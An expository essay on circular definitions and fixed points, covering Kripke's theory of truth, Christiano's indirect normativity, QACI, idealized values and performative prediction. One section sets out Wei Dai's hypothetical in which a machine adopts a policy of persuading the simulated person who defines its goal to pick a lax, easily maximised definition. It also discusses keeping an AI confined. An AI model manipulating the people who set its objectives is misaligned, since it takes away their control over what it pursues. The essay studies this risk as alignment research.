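The least fixed point of the definition of F has F(1, 0) = 1, because F(1, 0) calls F(0, F(1, 0)), and F(0, y) = 1 for every y. But many programming languages evaluate a function's inputs before calling it, so a program in one of them must compute F(1, 0) before it can make the outer call, and it never finishes.

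Saul Kripke used a similar construction to define truth for a language that can talk about its own sentences. The construction starts with no sentence marked true or false. It marks "Snow is white" as true because snow is white, then marks "'Snow is white' is true" as true in the next round, and so on. Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it eventually gets a truth value this way.

The liar, "This sentence is false", and the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", are both ungrounded. Fitting (1994), in *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood*, explains that the liar can't be true or false without contradiction, whereas the truth-teller could be either. The liar is like a chemist who always contradicts J, and the truth-teller is like one who always copies it. Fitting explores a further selection rule that makes the truth-teller false, since nothing supports its truth except the sentence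 itself. He doesn't argue that this rule is correct, and he points out that one could equally well prefer truth, with essentially the same mathematics.

### Keeping what all the solutions share

The least fixed point can lack a value even where only one value is possible. Charguéraud adapts an example from Zohar Manna and Adi Shamir:

f(x) = f(0) + f(1) if x is 0 or 1, and otherwise x.

For x = 0 this gives f(0) = f(0) + f(1), so f(1) must be 0. For x = 1 it gives f(1) = f(0) + f(1), so f(0) must be 0 too. But evaluating the definition step by step never ends, and the least fixed point has no value at 0 or 1.

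Manna and Shamir proposed a rule that does give the two zeros. Two partial functions are consistent if they agree wherever both have a value. Some solutions are consistent with every other solution, and the *optimal fixed point* is the one among these with values for the most inputs. Charguéraud describes it as containing as much as one can get out of the definition without arbitrary choices. Every circular definition of a partial function has an optimal fixed point, as long as there is at least one possible output. Fitting notes that Kripke's theory of truth contains the same concept, which the two fields arrived at independently.

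In general, no program can compute the optimal fixed point. Charguéraud suspects that this is why it has had little influence on the theory of programs, though he finds it the best tool for circular definitions in logic. The problem is less serious for J, because a specification doesn't have to be computable, but it would still matter to anyone who wanted to build a machine that approximates J.

A bigger problem for J is the universal answer, and another of Charguéraud's examples contains a miniature version of it:

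f(x) = 1 if f returns 1 for every input, and otherwise x.

Exactly two functions with a value for every input satisfy this. One returns 1 whatever the input, which is like J answering every question with V. The other returns each input unchanged, which is like J answering each question on its merits. The two agree only at 1, so the optimal fixed point can't have a value at any other input. This rule doesn't select V, but the possibility of that solution is enough to prevent J from answering nearly every other question. Any reason to prefer the second solution has to come from outside the equation.

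### How far an experiment narrows the choice

If we allow random answers, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one solution, but there may be more than one, and randomness can even add solutions. For example, if a person copies J's reply to a yes-or-no question, there are two solutions when J must answer definitely, and infinitely many when J can give each answer with any probability.

Facts from outside the circle can help determine the answer. In one of Kripke's examples, Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. If they have said nothing else, neither claim is grounded. But if Dean has also made one true statement about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false. If, in addition, everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false, Dean's claim is true. An experiment could give J this kind of outside fact.

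The calculations below are illustrations and don't come from any of the works above. Suppose J answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p. Each call is a new draw from a separate copy. In a fraction d of sessions, the person runs a perfectly reliable test and reports the result. In the others, she relies on J.

| What she does | Condition for a fixed point | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
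| Contradicts J | p = 1 − p | 1/2 |
| Copies J | p = p | every p from 0 to 1 |
| Tests with chance d, otherwise copies J | p = d + (1 − d)p | only 1, for any d above 0 |
| Takes the majority of three calls | p = 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| Tests with chance d, otherwise takes the majority of three calls | p = d + (1 − d)(3p² − 2p³) | only 1 if d is above 1/9; about 0.06, 0.44 and 1 if d = 0.05 |

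In the third row, even a one-in-a-million chance of a test is enough to make p = 1. Let q = 1 − p be the probability that J is wrong. Wrong answers come only from copying, and each round of copying loses a fraction d of them, so q = (1 − d)q. If d is above 0, q must be 0.

Taking a majority looks more careful than trusting a single reply, but it makes the experiment less effective. If almost all replies are correct, a vote removes the occasional error. If almost all replies are wrong, it removes the occasional correct answer just as efficiently. (With caching, the three replies would always be identical, and this would be the same as copying.)

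The figure of 1/9 comes from writing the last condition in terms of q:

q = (1 − d)(3q² − 2q³).

One solution is q = 0, where J is always right. For any other solution, we can divide by q to get 1 = (1 − d)(3q − 2q²). The maximum of 3q − 2q² is 9/8, at q = 3/4, so a solution with errors must satisfy (1 − d) · 9/8 ≥ 1, which means d is at most 1/9. There is one such solution when d = 1/9, with p = 1/4, and there are two when d is smaller.

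With d = 0.05, J can be wrong 94% of the time even though the person runs a perfect test in one session out of twenty, because other copies outvote the correct results.

If we start with some J and apply R repeatedly, the solution we approach depends on how often J is right at the start. If J is right half the time, p goes from 0.5 to 0.525 to about 0.561 and approaches 1. If J is always wrong, p goes from 0 to 0.05 to about 0.057 and approaches 0.06. Starting values above the solution near 0.44 lead to 1, and those below it lead to 0.06. Cousin_it had also asked whether an approximation to HCH would lead to the right fixed point, and in this example that depends on where the approximation starts.

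Repeating R doesn't always reach a fixed point. For a person who contradicts J, a starting value of 0.3 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. *The convergence of functions to fixedpoints of recursive definitions* (Manna and Shamir, 1977) gives a more general method for recursive definitions, based on a different notion of convergence. From any starting function, it reaches a fixed point that is "close" to the start. Every fixed point can be reached from some starting function, so choosing a starting function is itself a way to select a fixed point.

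The least fixed point handles the bad solution differently. Suppose the person makes her three calls at the same time and answers as soon as two replies agree. The calculation starts with no answers, and the test adds only correct ones, so wrong answers never appear. With d = 0.05, she gives the correct answer about 6% of the time and no answer the other 94%, which is much better than a wrong answer for someone about to drink the water.

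All of this assumes that the test is reliable. If it is right with probability r, the condition in the third row becomes p = dr + (1 − d)p, whose only solution is p = r. The experiment still determines a single answer distribution, but a test that is right 90% of the time gives a J that is right 90% of the time, however rarely anyone runs it.

Testing cannot settle some questions. If the question is "What will you answer to this question?", no fact about the world settles it before the person answers. If giving an answer helps to make it true, as with a self-fulfilling forecast, a test might confirm either answer. There is also no obvious experiment for whether God exists, or for many questions about what somebody ought to do. In such cases the person still needs well-founded queries or some other selection rule.

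J can also talk her out of a test that would have worked. Suppose each wrong reply includes an argument that testing is unnecessary, and she believes it. She then runs the test only in sessions where J's reply was already correct, so the test never corrects anything. The condition is again p = p, which every value from 0 to 1 satisfies. To avoid this, she has to decide before she reads J's reply whether to run the test, and report what she finds even if J disagrees.

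## Reflection inside a simulated world

A definition can include the laboratory as well as the person. If a program describes her, her room, her instruments and everything that happens there, running it gives the same result whatever happens outside. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) uses this idea to define a goal for a machine. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find out what is good instead of telling it what is good.

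Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" if a machine pursues it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI, and when he announced the post, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. A precise proposal does make objections easier to state. It also lets people who face a possible catastrophe concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to a simulated person with more time.

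### From brain data to a number

The definition first needs a mathematical description of a person. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, Christiano's method is to collect high-resolution data about a real human and take the simplest system that matches the data. We can write this as

H = the shortest program that reproduces D,

where D is the record. The length of that program is called the *Kolmogorov complexity* of D. For H to be useful, D should pair what the person saw and heard with what she then did, so that H can also respond to things she never encountered.

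Choosing the shortest program that reproduces the recording favors one that captures how the recorded person thinks. Such a program can be much shorter than the recording, and it continues past the recording's end. A program that contains the recording itself also reproduces it perfectly, but gives no clue to what she would do next.

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described how this can fail. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of her behaviour consists essentially of that description, and we learn nothing about her alone. Suppose the laws and initial state of the universe take 10,000 bits, her position in it takes another 1,000, and a separate model of her brain takes a trillion. Specifying her through the universe is far shorter, but it gives us no obvious way to substitute a different room. A similar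 problem arises if an agent with far greater resources is simulating her. The shortest program might then describe the simulator, and "what she would do in a new room" might mean whatever the simulator decides to show.

If H does describe her, the definition puts her in a virtual environment with a lot of computing power and lets her make virtual copies of herself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, describes her as spending centuries thinking about the nature of the good. She could staff a research institute with copies, save its state every evening and restart from an earlier day if the discussion went badly.

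*Superintelligence 21* describes her output as a value function, but in the discussion of Christiano's post it is a single number, U, which the machine tries to maximize. She can write a program to calculate U instead of typing the number herself. The program describes our world, including the machine, and calculates U from how well things go there.

Nobody could run all this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. The comparison makes U seem a little easier to estimate than it is, because number theory gives an excellent estimate of the number of primes below a large number, whereas a machine estimating U has to rely on what it knows about people.

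In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano describes how a machine could use a definition of this general kind. One option is to define U(w) as how good he would judge a possible world w to be after idealised reflection. The machine must then work out what its actions would do to the world, and philosophers disagree about how to define that. He prefers to define U′(a) as how good he would judge an *action* a to be after such reflection. The machine takes the action with the highest expected U′, and the person inside the definition can work out the decision theory. That person needs to understand the consequences of actions only as well as the machine does, because a hidden benefit can't affect the machine's choice if the machine can't anticipate that the person would see it.

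The machine never learns U′ for certain, so it acts on probabilities. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance that she would score some drastic action at 1 and a 30% chance that she would score it at 0, while a cautious action would get 0.6 either way. The drastic action has an expected score of 0.7. If the machine can first find out how she would score the drastic action, and doing so lowers the final score by 0.05, its expected score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.83. It therefore investigates before it acts, even without a separate instruction to be careful.

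In the 2012 discussion, one participant raised a worry that also arises for J, namely whether the person would be intelligent enough. Christiano hoped that if people like us can reason about what the process would produce, an AI as smart as us can too, perhaps by watching or asking us. He noted that this requires the process to work, and to work for the reasons we think it does.

### What a simulated experiment can find

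Suppose the chemist is in the virtual room with her bottle of well water. The programmers know where the water came from but nothing about its chemistry, so they have to choose a lead concentration for it or leave the bottle out. If they include the bottle and she tests the water, the result will be the concentration they chose.

Her experiments can reveal only what the simulation contains. She can still learn a lot of mathematics, since a proof that is valid in the simulation is also valid outside it. She can test software, and she can see how copies of herself react to an argument, to the extent that H is accurate. But if the programmers have made a mistake in the laws of physics, all her measurements will agree with the mistaken laws.

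Within these limits she is better off than the person who consults J. She can save and restart the whole room, so one simulated bottle is enough for both tests. A bacterial culture can grow for the five days it needs, and a detector she builds on Monday is still there on Friday. The order of the tests can affect what she finds, but the program has only one history, which fixes the order. She doesn't need an oracle to predict the copies, because she runs them and waits for the result, and this removes the circular equation and its competing solutions. The program still needs a time limit and a default output in case she never finishes.

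She could try to find the real well by brute force. With enough computing power, she could generate every short description of a universe and keep those that contain a record like D. The well would contain lead in some of these universes and not in others, so she would get only a probability that the real well contains lead, not a test result.

For most purposes she doesn't need the result, because she can define U to be high if the machine tests the water, then installs a filter if there is lead and leaves the well alone if there isn't. Similarly, she could answer a question about the weight of Mars with "do an experiment". This approach works for facts whose importance she can foresee, but not for a discovery that would have changed her mind about what matters, if nothing in the simulation would lead her to think of it.

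### Influencing a number that is already fixed

U is the output of a program with no inputs. How can a machine make it larger?

Vladimir Nesov answers a question of this kind in *Controlling Constant Programs*, using Newcomb's problem. A predictor has prepared two boxes. The open one contains 1,000 dollars. The closed one contains a million if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. Let A be the output of the agent's program, with 1 for the closed box alone and 2 for both boxes, and let P be the output of the predictor's program, which always equals A. The payoff is

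W = (1,000,000 if P = 1, otherwise 0) + (1,000 if A = 2, otherwise 0).

Every part of this is fixed by code, so W is already determined. But the agent has not yet worked out its own output, and it can prove two statements before it does:

- if A = 1, then W = 1,000,000;
- if A = 2, then W = 1,000.

If the agent's program looks for proofs of this form and outputs the action with the larger payoff, it outputs 1, and W is 1,000,000. An agent that treated only its own action as undecided would reason that taking both boxes brings 1,000 more whatever is in the closed box, so it would output 2 and get 1,000. Nesov concludes that the agent should work out for itself how the payoff depends on its decision, because a dependence written into the problem can leave out the predictor.

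The method is delicate because one of the two statements always has a false premise, and a false premise implies anything. If the agent could prove early on that it won't take both boxes, it could also prove that taking both would pay ten billion. In the comments, Nesov mentions a safeguard in which the agent performs any action that it proves it won't perform. If its reasoning is sound, it can then never find such a proof.

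Wei Dai, whom Nesov credits with the first decision theory of this kind, saw the problem it could cause for Christiano's proposal. If a machine can influence a fixed payoff through a predictor, it may also be able to influence U through the simulated person, who might end up with a definition that is easy to maximise but worthless. After further thought, Wei Dai considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever the person is supposed to output.

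Suppose the simulated person is choosing between a careful definition, under which the machine expects to reach U = 0.7, and a lax one that gives U = 1 for doing nothing. She compares them by running the machine's program and watching what it does. The machine can reason that U will be 0.7 if its program behaves honestly whenever someone like her runs it, and 1 if its program persuades her to choose the lax definition. So it adopts the second policy. She gets the same behaviour because she is running the same program, just as P equals A, even though no signal passes from the machine to the simulation.

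Nesov replied that the machine has no control over the simulated person if she doesn't listen to it. He called this a reverse version of the AI box problem, which is how to keep an AI confined. In his view, she should take no input from the machine and shouldn't run it in the simulation. He thought this added no new problem, since she has to avoid running any other unsafe AI there too.

Christiano answered that once the simulated researcher is powerful enough, she does let the machine into the simulated world, because that is how she controls it. A number that doesn't depend on the machine's behaviour gives the machine no reason to prefer one action over another. Nesov replied that the machine is meant to influence the value of U, but must not influence the people who write the definition of U. Wei Dai thought Christiano might regard even this as a rule of thumb, since the simulated researchers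 might find a safe way to reason about what the machine would do under each definition once they understood enough theory.

Nesov's distinction seems right, but it is hard to enforce on someone who also wants to know about our world. The universes she generates to find the real well also contain the real machine, so she has to run the machine to look for the well. She could look only at the years before anyone built the machine, though she would learn less, or she could study its code without running it. Neither option clearly removes the influence, because in Newcomb's problem P only has to get the answer right, even if it neither resembles A's code nor runs it.

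### People in an actual future

Christiano later saw another weakness in the 2012 definition. An AI might be very good at acquiring power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract number. To do so, it would have to draw conclusions about a vast calculation from what it observed of the world around it. He already doubted this step in 2012. It seemed to require the AI to assume that its environment was drawn from a distribution that favours simple computable worlds, and an AI that assumed this might conclude that it was living in a simulation whose owner had perverse motives.

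The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is mainly about how to get an AI to answer questions about what it knows when people can't check the answers themselves. A late section uses the answers to define a utility function in a new way. In the discussion of the report, Christiano told Wei Dai that these questions should be easy for the AI, because they combine simple predictions about humans with predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway.

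The definition starts with a person today. She can delegate the judgment to a person in a possible future, such as herself a little later, who has had more time to think and whom the AI has been protecting. That person can delegate in turn, forming a chain. Ideally, each person in the chain says what they want their own future to look like, much as they would give their AI its next instructions, and nobody has to evaluate a strange world from outside. If the AI predicts that it couldn't deliver that future, perhaps because it gathered too few resources earlier, it goes back and considers a different path.

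This avoids several difficulties of the virtual room. Nobody has to extract a person from brain data or predict what centuries of solitude would do to her. Her instruments measure real things, and if she thinks a digital process would judge better, she can delegate to one. Christiano would even like the people in the definition to be indistinguishable from real people, so that none of them thinks "I must be one of the hypothetical ones".

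But if the simulation includes the world, it also includes the single bottle of water, which is enough for only one test. If the AI tests the water for lead, the person at the end of that future knows about the lead and wants a filter. If it tests for bacteria instead, a different person knows there are no bacteria and may be quite content with the well. The AI's choice of test determines which of these people exists, and each judges from what she has found out. Comparing their satisfaction therefore means comparing judgments based on different facts.

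Wei Dai also asked whether the AI could predict people in very unlikely futures, which it would not need to understand to gain power. Dai questioned why someone at the end of the chain, busy with her own life, should have an opinion about what we should do now. We could copy her into a virtual room and ask, but the copy would know that her situation isn't real. Christiano answered that the definition should use people very similar to those who will actually exist, and ask them only about their own future.

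Christiano conceded that he didn't think the strong form of this could work. Suppose someone near the end of the chain realises that her history took a wrong turn. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different history and she won't exist, so she has a reason to say she is happy with how things went. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is theirs and prefer it for that reason. If everybody approves of whatever future they find themselves in, the AI has no incentive to aim for a better one. He thought many other ways of defining values had a worse version of the same problem.

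### Changing a question in the past

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) also uses real people in a real place, but locates them in the past. On one occasion, a person receives a question file and later produces an answer file. The machine's goal depends on what she would have answered if the question file had been different.

To make "if the file had been different" precise, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* introduces a "carver". Given a world and a piece of data in it, the carver returns

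1. a way to extract data from the same position in any other world,
2. everything in the given world except that piece of data,
3. a way to put another piece of data back alongside everything else.

The chemist illustrates the procedure. On Monday morning she receives a file of random characters, and on Friday evening she saves an answer. The procedure replaces the Monday file with one that asks "Does the well water contain lead?", runs the week forward from there under the laws of physics, and reads whatever is stored where the real answer file was saved. Her bottle was full on that Monday, so in the altered week she runs the test and the answer is "yes". If the replacement file asks about bacteria instead, a separate altered week begins, again with a full bottle.

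These are again separate copies. They start from one actual Monday, whereas Christiano's definition of J stipulated that the same days begin again. The answer depends on the real water, not on what programmers put in, so a machine that has to estimate the answer still needs evidence from the real well.

Finding the file is the hard part, because almost anything can count as containing a given file if we are free to choose how to decode it. *A rough sketch* acknowledges that in practice the extraction returns garbage from the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that the cases where it works are consistent enough to stand out from the noise.

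A long random file helps single out the real disk, as a rough calculation (not Leake's) shows. A random file of 1,000 bits has about one chance in 10^301 of appearing by accident at any particular place. A decoder that already contains the file could "find" it anywhere, but that decoder would need about 1,000 bits. If the real disk can be described in fewer bits, a definition that favours short descriptions will select the real disk. So the file should be much longer than the description of where it is. In the discussion of QACI, Leake's side described the question and answer more as coordinates that locate the user than as training data about her.

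The file may also have several real copies. If one is on her laptop and another is on a backup drive, and the carver replaces only the backup, she never sees the new question, and the "answer" is the one she gave in the actual week. More strangely, the same coordinates could pick out a matching record faked by aliens. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, build up the full mathematics from basic definitions and believe they have filled in most of the critical details.

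Because the interval is in the past, a machine switched on next year can't bribe or threaten the chemist. It might still influence her in the way that worried Wei Dai, if she spends part of an altered week predicting what the machine will do, and a critic of QACI asked for protection against this. She would also know at once that an altered week was hypothetical, because the real file was random noise and hers would contain a readable question. Christiano hoped to spare the people in ARC's definition that knowledge.

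### Somebody has to choose the room

The result of each of these definitions can depend on its starting point. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes thinking clearly while walking or lying face down on a couch, and being less charitable when hungry. This raises the question of whether the simulated person should be able to walk or get hungry. Leaving out hunger might improve her judgment, but being able to suffer from it may be part of what gives her empathy. The blog post argues that every such choice is an ethical decision disguised as a technical one, and that the proposal replaces "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", a question for which nobody has good intuitions.

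It also offers the reply that perhaps the right values stand out so clearly that almost any thinker eventually finds them, wherever they start. Then the details of the room would hardly matter. The author considers this possible but wouldn't bet the future on it. The precautions people suggest, such as protecting the simulated person from social pressure or from gradually becoming twisted by her surroundings, are some indirect evidence against it. Anyone who thinks these are needed already expects some rooms to produce worse answers than others.

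June Ku, who has designed a different formal method for deriving values, made a similar complaint that simulating a whole person reproduces biases along with good reasoning. The simulated person might stagnate in her moral blind spots, be driven subtly insane by her circumstances, or slowly become someone who no longer shares the original's values. Ku wants to extrapolate from *higher-order decision criteria*, the standards a person uses when deciding what to value or how to decide. She would accept changes of mind that satisfy those standards and treat changes with other causes, such as noise or mere association, as distortions.

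A questioner objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku had at first tried to extract the criteria directly from the brain and apply them, but came to think the brain is too messy for that. She replied that some simulation is unavoidable and that it has to take place in specific circumstances, which bring their own influences. Her remedy is to simulate many continuations of the same person, discount those that have drifted too far from the original, and combine the rest by a kind of parliamentary procedure.

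This should reduce the effect of any single odd room, but someone still has to choose the mixture of rooms. If quiet rooms tend to lead to one view and crowded rooms to its opposite, the first view wins when 600 of 1,000 sampled rooms are quiet, and the second wins when only 400 are. The result also depends on the voting rule. Another commenter pointed out that Ku's rule ranked outcomes but didn't specify how to compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have the continuations rank gambles too.

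Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, questions whether any such choice could be uniquely correct. In some of his examples, it seems clear which state of mind deserves more trust. Denny is about to buy a grand piano for 10,000 dollars, but he would donate the money if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Ernesto, trapped under a boulder, can't bring himself to cut off his hand, although on calm reflection he would want himself to do it. In general, though, there are many ways to idealise someone by making them better informed and more reflective, and they may lead to different values. Asking an idealised self which way to use doesn't help, because we first have to choose which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to decide for herself, though her possible idealised selves can inform the decision.

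Another of his examples, Francene, prefers New York to San Francisco for a holiday, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If reflection makes her consistent by reversing one of these preferences, her favourite city depends on which one. It is San Francisco if she reverses the first, Los Angeles if the second, and New York if the third.

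## Predictions that change what they predict

A simulated person can restart her week as often as she likes, but a living person consulted by a machine cannot. Christiano faces this limitation because he wants to build J as well as define it. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, he defines J by the equation J = R[J] so that a machine can compute it. The machine mostly predicts what the person would write. People then read the predictions and act on them, sometimes before the predicted event has happened.

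### A predictor and a log

Christiano assumes a program called Predict, which reads a sequence of observations and guesses the next one by sampling from a probability distribution over all binary sequences, conditioned on the observations so far. He assumes it predicts very well, even when the sequence depends on its output. If asked to predict what it won't predict, it outputs each possibility with equal probability. He also needs a source of random numbers that Predict can't predict.

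The machine keeps a log L of questions and answers. To answer Q, it adds Q to the end of the log and predicts what comes next:

J(Q) = Predict(L + Q).

In 99% of calls, the machine only makes this prediction. In the other 1%, it runs a training session. It draws a question, the person spends a few days on it with J available, and the question and her answer go into the log. Each question in the log is therefore followed by what she wrote with access to J. Given Q, a perfect predictor must return R[Q, J], so J = R[J]. The predictor only has to learn how the log continues, so nobody has to solve this equation.

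The 1% can grow, however, because the person calls J during a training session. If the same rule applies to her calls, each has a 1% chance of starting another session. With 50 calls per session, each session starts half a session on average, and the expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 sessions. With 100 calls or more, the expected total is infinite. (This calculation isn't Christiano's.) Christiano says that similar tricks can reduce the workload further, and a lower percentage would help. But there is only one person, so a new session interrupts the one she is in. J replies at once in the definition, but here she may have to spend days on another question before she gets the reply.

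### Which questions to practise on

In Christiano's first version, the training question is a random file. He points out that this makes the training nearly useless, because if 99.999% of possible questions are meaningless, a predictor can be right 99.999% of the time and still be wrong about every question that makes sense.

The person has trouble with random questions too. Suppose she flips 100,000 coins and they spell out a sensible question about the methodology of science. The probability of any particular sequence is about 1 in 10^30,000, so she may correctly infer that something suspicious is going on. Christiano hopes she would still behave sensibly, but he finds her behaviour hard to predict and essentially impossible to test. He links this to problems that Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev had raised with an earlier definition of his.

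He fixes this by training the predictor on the kind of question that J receives. Before each question, the machine writes a 0 or a 1 in the log. After a 0, the machine supplies the question and the predictor has to supply the answer, so J(Q) is now Predict(L + [0] + Q). After a 1, the predictor has to guess the question, and the machine takes its training questions from these guesses. If the guesses are good, training questions have the same distribution as the questions people put to J, so a sensible question is no longer evidence that it came from a person rather than from training.

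This fixes the problem with garbage, but the predictor now practices each kind of question in proportion to how often it comes up rather than how much it matters. If one call in 10,000 is about poisoned wells, the person really answers such a question about once in a million calls. The distribution of questions also becomes partly circular, because earlier questions lead to later ones. If chess questions lead only to more chess questions, a log that starts with chess can stay mostly chess, and the predictor gets little practice with anything else until somebody asks about it from outside.

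### The days are no longer the same

Christiano's definition stipulated that the same days restart for every question. The training sessions can't satisfy this, because one may take place in January and the next in March. If the chemist empties her bottle in January, she has to answer "cannot tell" in March, but she still has any detector she built in January.

In the 99% of calls that are only predictions, the machine predicts a session that would start now but never takes place, so the session can't affect any other call. Each of these predictions concerns a separate copy of today, while the real sessions all happen in one shared world. Chance decides which questions get a real session, so two identical machines with different random numbers could use up the bottle on different tests and give different answers from then on.

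A predicted experiment can also be misleading. Suppose the bottle is still full and the water contains lead, but the predictor gives this a 30% chance. Since Predict outputs a sample, about 30% of calls return something like "I ran the test and found lead", and the rest report a negative test, although nobody has run one. In the definition, every copy tests the same water and reports lead. A caller who asks many times and counts the replies learns only the probability the predictor assigns to lead.

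Christiano proposes handling changing circumstances by continually adding sensor readings to the log, to give the predictor information about its current environment. Without them, he expects its predictions to remain reasonable but to miss the context, which matters if her answer depends on it. The readings help in the chemist's case, because a camera image of the empty bottle makes it possible to predict "cannot tell" instead of a made-up test result.

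But sensor readings don't bring back the same days. If R_t describes what she would do with each question starting at time t, the most the machine can achieve is

J_t = R_t[J_t],

which is a different equation at each time. Her considered judgment in March can differ from her considered judgment in January because she has learned something, or only because someone has spilled the water. And once people act on J's answers, later readings partly record the effects of earlier predictions.

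### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* when they influence what they predict. In one of the paper's examples, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They describe a predictive model by its parameters θ, and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. There are then two natural meanings of "the best model":

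- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when each candidate is judged on the data it would itself produce.
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that this one produces. Anyone who retrains on those data gets the same model back.

Adding numbers to the paper's coin-flipping example shows how stable and optimal forecasts differ. Suppose that when someone forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, because the chance of heads is then also 0.75, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast is about 0.833. It overstates the chance of heads, which is then about 0.767, but its expected squared error is lower, at about 0.183, because it makes the coin more predictable.

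Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the world. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of data moves by at most εd. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability. The gradient of the loss function changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data, and the loss function curves upwards at least as strongly as a parabola with second derivative γ.

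Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, all starting points converge on the same model. For squared error on a single yes-or-no event, β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the true chance by less than one percentage point. The coin has ε = 0.2. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, and 0.248, and approaches 0.25.

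All three assumptions are needed to guarantee convergence. With a loss of yθ, which has no curvature, and an outcome y = εθ, the only stable model is θ = 0, but retraining from anywhere else jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. A stable model may not exist. In another of the paper's examples, the event happens if the forecast is below one half and doesn't happen otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Anyone who reads a published forecast can act against it, like a contrary chemist who can read J's probabilities.

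Retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can calm such swings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that this can reach a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. For example, suppose that near a stable forecast of 0.5, each point added to the forecast lowers the true chance by 1.2 points. Retraining on only the latest outcomes, starting from 0.6, gives 0.38, then about 0.64, then about 0.33, so the swings grow. If we instead average the outcomes of the last two rounds, the forecasts after 0.38 are about 0.51, 0.56, 0.45 and 0.49, and the swings gradually die out.

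Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the map D never changes, so the same model produces the same distribution whenever someone uses it. This assumption is close to Christiano's stipulation about the same days. It is plausible for a lender with thousands of similar applicants each month. It does not hold for the well, where the first test uses up the water, or for a forecast about whether a particular bank will fail.

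### Two honest forecasts for one bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below one half, few depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.2. If the forecast is one half or more, depositors panic, and the bank fails with probability 0.95.

| Published forecast | Chance of failure | Expected squared error |
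|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.95 are both self-fulfilling. When a forecast matches the true chance p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the calm forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the panic forecast. The error is lower in a panic because the outcome is more certain. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected error therefore publishes 0.95 and helps to ruin the bank, though she has no wish to harm it.

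Retraining gives no reason to prefer either forecast. If the newspaper starts below one half, its next forecast is 0.2; otherwise it is 0.95. The convergence theorem doesn't apply because at one half a tiny change in the forecast causes a large change in the outcome, and no finite ε can describe that.

The same ambiguity affects Christiano's predictor. If its forecast goes into the log and depositors read it before the bank's fate is known, the predictor can output either number and still predict itself well.

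### When a good score rewards a wrong forecast

Forecasters are often paid according to a *proper scoring rule*, under which someone who believes an event has probability q gets the highest expected score by reporting q. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Squared error, treated as a penalty, is an example. The guarantee that reporting q is optimal assumes that the report doesn't influence the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules still makes it.

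Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption that a report doesn't affect the outcome. If f(p) is what the expert believes the probabilities will be when she reports p, an honest report is a fixed point, p = f(p). They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any report p that gives no outcome probability 0 or 1, there is an f for which p is the only fixed point but some other report has a higher expected score. This can happen even when changing the report by one percentage point changes f(p) by less than one point.

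For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the reason takes only a few lines. The expected squared error of reporting p is

f(1 − f) + (p − f)²,

where f stands for f(p). At an honest report, a tiny exaggeration hardly increases the second term, because the square of a tiny number is much tinier. But it can reduce the first term noticeably by making the outcome more certain. Setting the derivative to zero gives

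p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − 1/2).

So unless the best-scoring report is 0 or 1, its error equals the strength of its influence times its distance from one half. For the coin, the error is 0.2 × 0.333, or about 0.067, which is the difference between 0.833 and 0.767.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is drawn from a reasonably smooth distribution, there is zero probability that an optimal report is also honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. The bank above is an exception because its depositors react only at one half, so a small exaggeration elsewhere has no effect.

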